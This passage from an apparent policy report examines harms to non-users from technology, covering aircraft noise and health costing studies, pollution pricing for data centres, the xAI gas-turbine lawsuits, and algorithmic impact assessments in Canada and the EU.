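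The new results also give a reason to concentrate flights. If each of the four invented neighbourhoods has 1,000 adults, spreading the flights over all four, at a DNL of 50.6, would leave roughly 220 people highly annoyed in each, or 880 in total. Putting all the flights over one neighbourhood would raise its DNL to 56.7 and leave roughly 400 highly annoyed there and nobody elsewhere. The total falls by more than half, but the people under the track are worse off. They may also react more strongly than these figures suggest if the jets arrive suddenly, because the survey covered people's experience of ordinary airport noise over the previous year. The best place for a concentrated track is over land where few people live, which is roughly where the Phoenix routes used to be.

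### Delay savings and health in Queens

The FAA argues that satellite routes save fuel and time and cut emissions across millions of flights. Lower carbon emissions also benefit people who never fly. In Phoenix the FAA objected that going back to the old routes once the new ones were in use would require changes to air traffic control and aircraft systems, as well as new safety reviews. To decide whether a route is worthwhile, someone has to compare its savings with the harm to the people below.

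Zafari and colleagues attempted this for a departure route from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Planes normally took off over thinly populated areas, including a tennis stadium. During the US Open, controllers sent them over densely populated parts of Queens instead, so that jet noise wouldn't disrupt the matches. In 2012 this route, called the "TNNIS Climb", came into use all year. The noise in Queens was foreseeable, since the route was created to keep jet noise away from the stadium.

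The researchers compared year-round use with a return to tennis matches only, for 83,807 residents with a DNL above 60. Their simulation followed people from age 41 until death, one year at a time, and calculated their medical costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. They assumed that:

- residents would have had a DNL below 50 without the year-round route;
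- the noise raised the risk of cardiovascular disease by 14%, based on a study near Heathrow Airport in London;
- the noise raised the risk of an anxiety disorder by 79%, based on a survey that did not separate levels of noise;
- the route saved $127 million a year in airline operating costs and $20 million in passengers' time.

The savings estimate came from a five-day test in February 2012. The Global Gateway Alliance, an advocacy group, reported that delayed flights at nearby Kennedy Airport fell from 204 to 12 and the average delay fell from 45.7 to 25.3 minutes. It published neither its data nor its method. Zafari and colleagues multiplied the result by 73 to scale the five days up to a year.

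Restricting the route again would cost $11,288 more per resident over a lifetime, after subtracting savings on illness, and would add 1.13 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). This works out to $10,006 per QALY. American health researchers commonly consider anything below $50,000 per QALY good value, and the result was below that threshold in about 75% of simulations that randomly varied the assumptions. In 25% of the simulations, restricting the route both saved money and improved health.

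The result depends heavily on the assumption that aircraft noise causes anxiety. Without it, the cost rises to $208,107 per QALY, well above the usual limits. The assumed effect is also very large, raising the yearly risk of anxiety from 18% to about 32%. The 18% seems to be the share of Americans with any anxiety disorder, while the noise survey concerned generalized anxiety disorder, which is much rarer. If so, the estimate exaggerates the harm. When the researchers counted only residents with a DNL above 65, the cost was $69,401 per QALY, because the same savings on delays were divided among fewer people.

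Other choices favoured the route. The study probably overstated the savings by scaling up five good days to a whole year. On-time departures at LaGuardia fell from 82% in 2012 to 77% in 2016, though other causes may have hidden a benefit. The study also left out lost sleep, effects on children's education and any benefit from cleaner air. One of its five authors belonged to Queens Quiet Skies, a group that campaigns against aircraft noise. The $10,006 is therefore weak evidence about this route. The model is more useful for showing which facts the FAA would need, above all reliable records of delays and a better estimate of how noise affects mental health.

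### A narrower environmental review

The FAA conducted its review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which later influenced assessments of government algorithms. NEPA requires federal agencies to study and disclose the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. An action with significant effects needs a full environmental impact statement, while an action with minor or unknown effects needs a shorter environmental assessment. A categorical exclusion, as in Phoenix, requires neither. Once an agency has studied the harm an action would cause, NEPA does not forbid the action.

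In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in a case about a planned railway in Utah, narrowing what courts can demand under NEPA (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The justices held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study separate projects upstream and downstream of it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) also told judges to defer to an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of a study if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A deficient impact statement does not necessarily cancel a project. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

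The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, has also withdrawn its government-wide rules for these reviews. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the council had no authority to issue binding rules, and that President Trump ordered their withdrawal in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect that April and became final in January 2026. Each agency now relies on its own procedures. The FAA's new procedures, issued in June 2025, limit an environmental assessment to 75 pages plus appendices and normally to one year. They still allow extra review for routes that are "highly controversial on environmental grounds", but this requires a substantial dispute about the analysis itself, not just opposition to the route. Residents can hardly raise such a dispute if they have not seen the analysis.

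A case like Phoenix's would probably be harder to win today, though not hopeless. The limit on studying separate projects matters little for flight paths, because the noise comes directly from the planes. The duties to consult the city about historic sites and parks come from other laws, which the Supreme Court did not address in the railway case. But judges might now defer to the FAA's opinion that a route was unlikely to be controversial. They could also leave the route in use while the FAA corrected its study, unless they had reason to think the corrected study might change the agency's decision. Phoenix negotiated its settlement after the court had thrown out the new routes, and a city without such a ruling would have much less to bargain with.

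## Pricing the air pollution caused by data centres

Zafari and colleagues had only weak evidence about how aircraft noise affects health. Economists who price air pollution have stronger evidence, because decades of studies link dirty air to early deaths. They have recently applied their methods to data centres, buildings full of servers that run AI models and other online services. Most of the pollution comes from the power plants that supply the electricity, and some comes from diesel generators or gas turbines on site. The exhaust can travel hundreds of miles, so the people who breathe it may not know that a data centre helped cause it.

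### From tons of pollution to dollars

Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, put a price on the air pollution from each US industry. Their calculation has five steps:

1. Tons emitted: a government inventory lists how much of each pollutant every source releases in a year.
2. Dispersion: a model of wind and atmospheric chemistry estimates how much worse the air gets in each county.
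3. Exposure: the researchers count the people in each county by age.
4. Illness and death: medical studies indicate how many extra cases to expect from the extra pollution.
5. Money: the researchers give each illness and death a value in dollars.

Most of the damage comes from early deaths, and fine particles cause most of those. Power plants release some of these particles directly, while others form in the air from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, calculates the deaths as follows:

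extra deaths = P × m × (1 − e^(−β × ΔC))

P is the number of people in an age group, and m is the share of them who die in a normal year. ΔC is the increase in fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre of air, and β measures how strongly deaths respond to that increase.

Suppose a power plant adds 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre to the air pollution in a county with a million adults, 1% of whom die each year. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives two values of β used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 0.00639 and 0.01133, which imply about 6 and 11 extra deaths a year. Nobody could pick those people out from the 10,000 others who die in the county each year, so the harm can be found only by calculation.

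Economists value deaths in dollars using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The evidence comes from surveys and from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. At $10 million per death, the county's loss is between $64 million and $113 million a year.

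Muller and colleagues first calculated the damage from all US emissions in 2002. They then added one ton of one pollutant at one place and ran the calculation again. The increase is the marginal damage, the harm in money done by one more ton at that place. They repeated this for six pollutants at about 10,000 sources. The total is a sum over all sources and pollutants:

total damage = sum of (tons emitted × marginal damage per ton)

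Air pollution in the United States did $184 billion of damage in 2002. Coal-fired power plants did more damage than any other industry, between 0.8 and 5.6 times the value they added to the economy.

### One power plant, two sites

A hypothetical gas-fired plant, with all figures invented, shows how much location can matter. The plant emits the same amount at both sites.

| Pollutant | Tons a year | Marginal damage, rural site | Marginal damage, urban site | Total, rural site | Total, urban site |
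|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 200 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Fine particles | 20 | $50,000 | $400,000 | $1 million | $8 million |
| Sum | 220 | – | – | $2 million | $11 million |

Fine particles make up only 9% of the weight but cause 73% of the damage at the urban site. If a company reported only its total tons, the sites would look the same.

Han and colleagues made a similar comparison with real emissions from Intel's chip factory in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. They estimated that the factory's own emissions cause $14–21 million in damage a year, and that the same factory would cause $23–36 million at a planned site in Licking County, Ohio, a much less crowded area outside Columbus. Pollution from generating the factory's electricity added $12–17 million in Arizona and $70–120 million in Ohio.

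The more rural site was worse, probably because more people live downwind of Ohio and power plants in the eastern United States pollute more. A developer who looks only at the people living near a site can therefore choose the wrong one.

Han and colleagues estimated the health cost of the electricity needed to train one large AI model, about 30 gigawatt-hours. The health cost was $230,000 at a data centre in Oregon and $2.5 million at one in Iowa, more than the Iowa electricity bill of $2.1 million. The Oregon bill was $2.2 million, so a company comparing only electricity bills would have had a small reason to prefer Iowa.

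### Estimates for all US data centres

In the latest version of their paper, first released as *The Unpaid Toll*, Han and colleagues divide the United States into 14 electricity regions and calculate data centres' share of the electricity used in each. They attribute that share of the pollution from every power plant in the region to data centres, then estimate the health effects with COBRA, an EPA model for quick assessments. They add pollution from backup diesel generators, assuming that these emit 10% of what their permits allow.

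| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (terawatt-hours) | 176 | 325 | 580 |
| Health cost | $6.7 billion | $11.7 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Range | $5.0–8.3 billion | $8.9–14.4 billion | $16.0–25.9 billion |
| Early deaths | 433 | 705 | 1,262 |
| Cost per household | $47 | $79 | $142 |

These national figures are modest, with data centres accounting for about 1.3% of the health damage from all fuel burned outside vehicles in 2023. But the cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average and 200 times the cost in the least-affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, whose coal plants help power data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

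Backup generators also affect people outside the places that host them. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, but nine other counties and cities bore a higher cost per household from Virginia's generators. The largest total cost fell on Montgomery County, Maryland, which has no authority over what is built in Virginia.

The ranges in the table are too narrow because they reflect uncertainty about how pollution affects health, but not about how much pollution there will be. COBRA's emissions data come from projections that include only regulations in place by May 2018, and the figures for backup generators in every state are based on records from Virginia. Han and colleagues warn against using the results to support or oppose any particular data centre.

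Muller criticizes the study for using 2023 data on a fast-growing industry and for relying on state totals. He used records of about 2,800 individual data centres and power-plant emissions mostly from 2025. He estimated that the data centres used 250 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and caused $24.6 billion of damage, $20 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution.

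Only the $4.6 billion is comparable with Han and colleagues' estimate. It works out to $18 of damage per megawatt-hour, compared with $38 for 2023 in their study. Part of the gap arises because they count illness as well as deaths, and their older projections may overstate emissions. But the assumed strength of the link between particles and deaths could explain the whole gap. When Muller used a stronger link from another medical study, total damage rose by $6.1 billion, which more than doubled the part due to local pollution.

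He also compares the damage with the industry's economic output, and finds that it was about 5% of output nationally but more than five times output in North Dakota. In a rough calculation, he assigns 15% of data centres' electricity to AI. If AI raised the country's output by 0.5%, the gain would be worth about 40 times the damage from that electricity. That is a good argument against giving up AI to avoid the pollution, but the people who gain from higher output are not necessarily the people living downwind. The gain also doesn't justify pollution that a company could cheaply avoid while keeping the benefits.

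Neither study covers other customers' electricity bills. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that data centres bring lasting gains in local employment but also push up house prices and, after a delay, electricity prices. PPC Land presented the industry's side in its coverage of a study by the accounting firm PwC, under a headline claiming there is "no proof they raised your energy bills". PwC estimated that the industry supported 5.5 million US jobs in 2024, most of them indirectly. Where customers pay more for power from existing plants, the increase is partly a pecuniary externality, because the plants' owners gain what the customers lose. Building new plants and power lines is a real cost, and regulators decide how to split it between data centres and other customers.

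### The value of a life and of a ton of carbon

Muller and colleagues valued a statistical life at $6 million in 2011 and tested values from $2 million to $10 million. If deaths account for nearly all the damage, the choice of value alone can change the total fivefold.

They also had to decide whether to value every death equally. In their main calculation, they valued each death by the years of life lost, at about $265,000 a year for a 35-year-old worker. By this method, the death of someone with five years left to live costs roughly $1.2 million instead of $6 million. They acknowledge that this method is controversial. The choice matters a great deal for air pollution, which mostly kills older people. In his 2026 paper, Muller values every death equally, at $10 million, as is standard practice.

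Greenhouse gases need a different price, the social cost of carbon, which is the value today of all the future harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. A ton does about the same harm wherever a plant emits it. But the estimate depends on how the climate and the economy will develop over many decades, and on how much weight to give people not yet born. Muller and colleagues used about $7 a ton in 2011. Muller now uses $190, a figure from the Biden administration, and also tests an earlier figure of $50.

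| Price of a ton of carbon dioxide | Total damage from US data centres, 2025 |
|---|---|
| $190 | $24.6 billion |
| $50 | $9.9 billion |
| $0 | $4.6 billion |

A company should report climate damage and local air pollution separately. If it combines them, a change in the carbon price could make a data centre look much cleaner even if local air pollution hasn't fallen.

The US government has moved away from both kinds of value. In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the group of agencies that produced the official social cost of carbon and withdrew its work. In its January 2026 analysis of new pollution limits for gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had suggested more certainty than the science allowed. Muller writes that $10 million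 "had been" the EPA's preferred value of a statistical life.

The EPA is right that the figures are uncertain, since the two studies differ by a factor of two. But when an agency compares costs and benefits in dollars, it can easily treat a benefit without a dollar value as zero, which is far outside the range of either study. Publishing the range would be a better way to avoid false precision. Companies can still use the old values in their own decisions, but without an official figure, each can choose the value that suits it.

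### Average and marginal accounting

Pricing a data centre's pollution also requires deciding which power plants' emissions to attribute to it, because the grid mixes electricity from all of them. Average accounting assigns every user in a region the same mix. Marginal accounting counts the plants that would produce more if the data centre used more electricity. Marginal damage, the harm from one more ton of pollution, is a separate concept. Muller, for example, combines marginal damage per ton with average emissions per megawatt-hour.

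The two methods can give opposite advice. Suppose coal power does $100 of health damage per megawatt-hour, gas does $10 and hydropower does none.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | 80% hydropower, 20% coal | 50% coal, 50% gas |
| Average damage per megawatt-hour | $20 | $55 |
| Plants that meet extra demand | Coal | Gas |
| Marginal damage per megawatt-hour | $100 | $10 |

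Region A's electricity is cleaner on average, but its dams already use all the water they have, so any extra electricity comes from coal. In Region B, the coal plants already run at full power, so gas meets the extra demand. A company that moves 1,000 megawatt-hours of computing from B to A would report a $35,000 reduction in damage under average accounting, but the move would actually increase damage by $90,000.

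Marginal accounting suits a decision like this because its baseline is what would happen without the move. Average accounting is for dividing the total damage among all users, which marginal accounting can't do because its figures generally don't add up to the total.

Marginal figures are also limited because they usually describe how existing plants respond over the next few minutes or hours, while a large new data centre will run for many years. A utility may build a gas plant for it or keep an old coal plant open, and Han and colleagues point out that growing demand from data centres is already delaying the closure of some coal plants. A company deciding where to build needs to estimate which plants will be built or kept open because of its choice, and neither average nor short-term marginal figures provide this.

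### Sending computing work where electricity is cheapest

A company with data centres in several places can choose where to process each request, a technique called geographical load balancing. If its software minimizes the electricity bill, it sends as much work as possible to places with cheap power, which moves the pollution there too.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, simulated this for a large language model running at ten data centres in the United States, Europe and Asia over 18 days. The cheapest schedule sent extra work to Texas, where electricity cost little but caused more carbon emissions or used more water than in some other places. To prevent such concentrations, they added two terms to the objective function:

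electricity cost + a × (carbon emissions of the worst-affected site) + b × (water use of the worst-affected site)

The weights a and b determine how much extra the company will pay to relieve the worst-affected site. The terms include only that site, so the software can't improve its objective by making a clean place dirtier just to make the sites more equal. The table shows the results when work could go to any of the ten sites.

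| Schedule | Electricity cost per site | Carbon, average site (tons) | Carbon, worst site (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest electricity | $29,170 | 118 | 205 |
| Lowest total carbon | $47,708 | 91 | 167 |
| Nearest data centre | $47,038 | 112 | 143 |
| With the added terms | $37,643 | 106 | 139 |

The added terms cut emissions at the worst-affected site by 32% compared with the cheapest schedule, but raised the electricity bill by 29%. A company that had been sending every request to the nearest data centre would save 20% on its bill by switching to the schedule with these terms. Minimizing total carbon cost more than this schedule and was worse for the worst-affected site, because it concentrated work in the places with the cleanest electricity.

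Some of the cost arises because the software had to place each request without knowing later demand or prices. With perfect foresight, the bill would have been $36,106 and the worst site's emissions 129 tons.

Li and colleagues measured carbon and water but did not measure air pollution directly, assuming that carbon emissions are a good guide to local pollution. But three of the four researchers later worked on Han and colleagues' study, which found that across 13 US data-centre locations of one large technology company, places with lower carbon emissions tended to have slightly higher health costs per unit of electricity. Li and colleagues' simulation also counted pollution at the data centre's location, although the people who breathe it may live near a power plant in another state.

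Han and colleagues therefore tested a schedule that includes health costs. For each site and each five-minute period, the software adds the electricity price to an estimate of the health damage from using one more unit of electricity there. The health estimate works like Pigou's tax, except that the company applies it to itself and pays no one. They tested the schedule on the same 13 locations, using the company's 2023 electricity use and assuming that each site could take up to 1.5 times its usual load.

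| Schedule | Electricity cost | Health cost | Carbon (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual distribution of work | $757 million | $393 million | 6.60 |
| Cheapest electricity | $715 million | $416 million | 6.67 |
| Lowest carbon | $766 million | $404 million | 6.12 |
| Electricity and health costs together | $734 million | $292 million | 6.51 |

A schedule that counts health costs adds $19 million to the electricity bill compared with the cheapest schedule, and avoids $124 million of health damage. The company would still pay less than it did in 2023.

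The cheapest schedule does not always increase health costs. When Han and colleagues changed the limit on each site's load to 1.2 or 2 times the usual amount, it reduced them by about 5% or 6%. The lowest-carbon schedule increased health costs in all three cases, by 3% to 4%. A company that shifts its work to cut carbon may therefore harm people's health without knowing it. The health estimates are rough and count only deaths from fine particles, but the data come from an existing service, WattTime, which any large company could use.

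Minimizing the total health cost can still concentrate pollution in one area, just as satellite-guided flight paths can concentrate noise. Han and colleagues suggest adding limits for each region, but have not tested them. *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* (Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues, 2024) argues that fairness between regions should be a priority in managing AI systems. To apply this to air pollution, a company would need to define regions by where people breathe the exhaust instead of where its servers are.

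### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, installed gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid to supply all the power it wanted. The first were for its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and later ones were for a second project, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

The county health department in Memphis gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, after the company had been running turbines there for about a year. The city had sampled the air on two days that June and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. It did not test for ozone, which forms from nitrogen oxides in sunlight. Two days of sampling is also a poor guide to a year of exposure, and the increase in the county example above, 0.1 micrograms of fine particles, would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

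The main legal dispute is now about Southaven. In February 2026, Simon published drone images and reported that xAI was still defying EPA rules there (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). On April 14, the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, alleging that they installed and ran 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). By July, emails from regulators showed that the number of turbines without permits had reached 59, about twice what the company had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

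The company argued that the turbines were "mobile sources", a category that includes vehicles, and that the law allowing private groups to bring such suits was unconstitutional. It also tried to pause the case by telling an appeals court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting. Judge Debra Brown rejected the first two arguments on October 30 and let the suit go ahead, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

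The Justice Department sided with the company and asked Brown to dismiss the suit. On October 19 she allowed the department to join the case but not to end it on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice calls suits like the NAACP's "an essential backstop" because residents can bring them when regulators fail to act (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026).

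The military argument is about benefits to outsiders, which could be large. But the plaintiffs are seeking permits and pollution controls, so the relevant comparison is between turbines with and without controls. Grok's value to the military would justify running turbines without controls only if xAI could not have got the power in time any other way.

Pollution accounting is in one respect simpler for Southaven than for a data centre on the grid. The turbines exist because of the data centre, so average and marginal accounting give much the same answer. Han and colleagues left such on-site power plants out of their national estimate because they were still uncommon. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the alleged emissions at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. For comparison, Han and colleagues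 assumed that the backup generators of all Virginia's data centres emit about 1,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

Pricing the 5,000 tons requires an estimate of the damage, in dollars, that each additional ton of nitrogen oxides does in Southaven. Every $1,000 of damage per ton would add $5 million a year to the total. That total would be no more reliable than the emissions figure, which is an allegation and could be too high if it assumes that every turbine runs all year. Instruments in the exhaust stacks would measure the turbines' actual emissions, and xAI is in the best position to install them and publish the readings.

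A national total would also not show who lives nearby. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. They breathe pollution from a plant that Mississippi regulates, and they have no vote over the officials who decide on its permits.

Even if the NAACP wins, the neighbours may get cleaner air but no compensation. A court can order a company to obtain permits and install pollution controls, but penalties in a Clean Air Act suit go mainly to the US Treasury. As Han and colleagues point out, the EPA treats fine particles as harmful even below the legal limits, so turbines that have permits and comply with the law can still make people ill.

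## Government impact assessments in Canada and the European Union

Canada requires federal departments to study the likely effects of decision-making software before they use it. The European Union will soon require the same of many public bodies and some companies. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) set out an influential early plan for such studies, modelled partly on environmental reviews like the one the FAA avoided in Phoenix. An agency would assess its own software, open it to outside researchers and tell the public about it before buying it. Members of the public could comment and challenge an assessment they thought inadequate. Canada's version, launched in 2019, keeps the self-assessment and public disclosure but gives the public no formal way to challenge an assessment.

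### Who must complete Canada's assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as deciding who can enter the country, who gets a benefit and which drugs can go on sale. The directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score or a summary.

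Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds about 97 federal institutions. The tax agency, the armed forces, research projects and national security systems are exempt, though the government encourages departments to apply the directive to security systems where they can. Software from before April 2020 is exempt until a department significantly modifies it.

The guide uses "clients" to mean the people and businesses that a department serves. A visa applicant is a client but also a non-user, because the officer uses the software and the applicant has usually agreed to nothing. So the directive exists largely to protect one group of non-users, the people the decisions are about. It does less for others affected by those decisions, and it does not apply to software that makes no decision about a client. A program for redesigning flight paths would probably fall outside it, even if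 many people lived under those paths.

### How the answers become a score

The assessment is an online questionnaire that a department fills in when design begins and again before launch. The department publishes the second version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce risk.

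| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total risk | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| Total mitigation | 41 | 77 |

A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, places the system in one of four impact levels. The requirements in this table come from the 2023 version of the directive, which the government amended in 2025.

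| Level | Score | Expert review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | One expert | Plain-language notice | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | One expert | Notice and a published description | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Two experts | Notice and a published description | A human | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

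*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that a human must still make the final decision at the two highest levels.

Suppose a system has a risk score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which is low enough for the software to decide cases alone. Consultations are worth only 10 mitigation points, so the department could get this reduction without consulting anyone.

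The weights also limit how much the impact questions can add to a system's score. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 of them, and no points elsewhere, would score 31% and be placed in Level II. No real system would score so unevenly, but questions about data can add more points than questions about harm.

Departments that don't know an answer must "select the lowest score option for the question". This is a poor rule for harms to non-users, because a department that never looked for a harm will score lower than one that looked and found it.

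Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department, has published successive versions of one assessment. They use the tool's older scale, which has 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The risk score was 54 in both the first version and version 2.2, while the mitigation score rose from 37 to 38. Both mitigation scores are just over 80% of the maximum, so the department could reduce its risk score to 46. The reduction did not change the requirements, because 54 points (43% of the maximum) and 46 points (37%) are both in Level II. The department needed one expert review but did not need approval to launch.

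### Which questions would reveal harm to people who are not clients

A score can't show who would be harmed, so a reader has to look at the answers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists every question. The decisions it mentions include the "possession and acquisition licence", which Canadians need to own a gun.

Suppose a department wants software to help officers decide who gets a firearms licence. The client is the applicant. If the software recommends a licence for a violent man, his family is in the most danger, even though they are not clients.

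| Subject of the question | Would an honest answer cover the family? |
|---|---|
| Positive effects on "clients and Canadian society" (2.3) | Only as a benefit, such as fewer shootings |
| Harms that clients, the media, auditors or parliament have already raised (3.6) | Yes, if someone has reported them |
| Effects on the health and well-being of individuals (8.13) | Yes, if the official thinks beyond the applicant |
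| Effects on the environment (5.10 and 8.15) | No |
| Accuracy for different groups of clients (8.16 and 8.17) | No |
| Clients who will suffer the most significant negative effects (8.18) | No |
| Effects of wrongly including or overlooking someone (8.21) | Yes, because a wrong approval endangers them |
| Consulting "clients or communities" that the system will harm (10.4) | Possibly, through a women's shelter, for example |
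| A way to challenge the decision (12.10) | No, only clients have one |

A careful official could therefore record the danger in at least two places, but a hurried one could complete the form without thinking of the family, because most of the detailed questions are about clients. The form also covers benefits more broadly than harms, since benefits to society as a whole count as a reason to automate, while the question about who will suffer most covers only clients. Changing "clients" to "people" in question 8.18 would fix much of this with almost no effort.

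Small harms to many people are harder to record in the tool. It defines its impact levels partly by effects on "individuals or communities", but its questions about rights, health and money mention only individuals. If software approved night flights one application at a time, the harm would come from the total number of flights. Each approval would have little effect on any one sleeper, so an official could truthfully choose "little to no impact" every time.

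A higher impact level does not help non-users much either. Departments post notices where they deliver the service and explain refusals to the clients they refuse. For example, someone who wants to know why a neighbour got a gun licence receives neither a notice nor an explanation.

### Missing and late assessments

Departments were slow to comply at first. Borthwick's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (2021) reported that ten months after the directive became binding on new systems, departments had submitted only one assessment. The public register held 18 by April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Later that year, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department. Officials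 told the Forum's researchers that assessments were better when people from different professions worked on them together.

Many uses of AI involve no administrative decision, so the small number of assessments doesn't prove that departments broke the rules. In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Some of those may still need an assessment, because the directive also protects federal employees and job applicants. None of the register fields that Das and colleagues describe shows whether a system needs an assessment or has one. Adding this information would make missing assessments easy to count.

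Some assessments were also published late. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* acknowledged that it was unclear when departments had to publish. Amendments in April 2023 resolved this by requiring departments to publish both the assessment and the findings of the expert review before launch. Missing this deadline carries no fixed penalty, but the Treasury Board can choose any measure that the law on government finances allows.

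The government amended the directive again on June 24, 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made senior officials more accountable and improved testing and monitoring. The questionnaire grew from 85 questions to 106, and the maximum score for consultations rose from 2 points to 10. *SCITUS* (2026) gives June 24, 2026, as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

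*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a Government of Canada draft of the amendments, included a duty to record "client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides" and to use the records to correct problems. Under this wording, a complaint from a non-client would have no category of its own, but a department could log the harm as an unexpected impact.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

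The AI Act, the European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), imposes special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding on welfare benefits, school admissions or asylum claims. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. Under article 27, some deployers have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system:

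- public bodies;
- private companies that provide public services;
- companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

Article 27 exempts high-risk AI used in critical infrastructure, which includes safety components for managing road traffic and for supplying water, gas and electricity. A city that uses such a system to control traffic therefore does not have to carry out an assessment under the article, although traffic control can clearly make some people better off and others worse off.

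Each assessment must describe how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system. It must also list the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" in that setting and the specific risks to them. Finally, it must explain who will supervise the system and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

The wording about affected people is broader than most of Canada's questions. If software helps decide whether a mother keeps her housing benefit, her children are likely to be affected too, so a deployer that lists only applicants has left out part of what the article requires. But the focus on fundamental rights narrows the scope. Losing a home clearly involves a child's rights, while a slightly longer wait for thousands of people may not seriously interfere with any one person's rights.

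The deployer sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, using a template that the EU's AI Office must provide. The deployer does not need the regulator's approval to go ahead. The Act also lets anyone complain to the regulator if they believe a deployer has broken the Act's rules, whether or not the system made a decision about them. This right is wider than the one Canada gives, but it does not include compensation.

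These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the kinds of systems that article 27 covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so there is no record of compliance yet.

The Netherlands has piloted a similar assessment. In its report on the pilots, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended finding out whether the Dutch assessment could meet the requirements of article 27, and making it easier for municipalities that use the same algorithm to share their work. Sharing saves effort, but the people a system affects can differ from town to town, so each town would still have to check who is affected there.

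### Whether assessments change decisions

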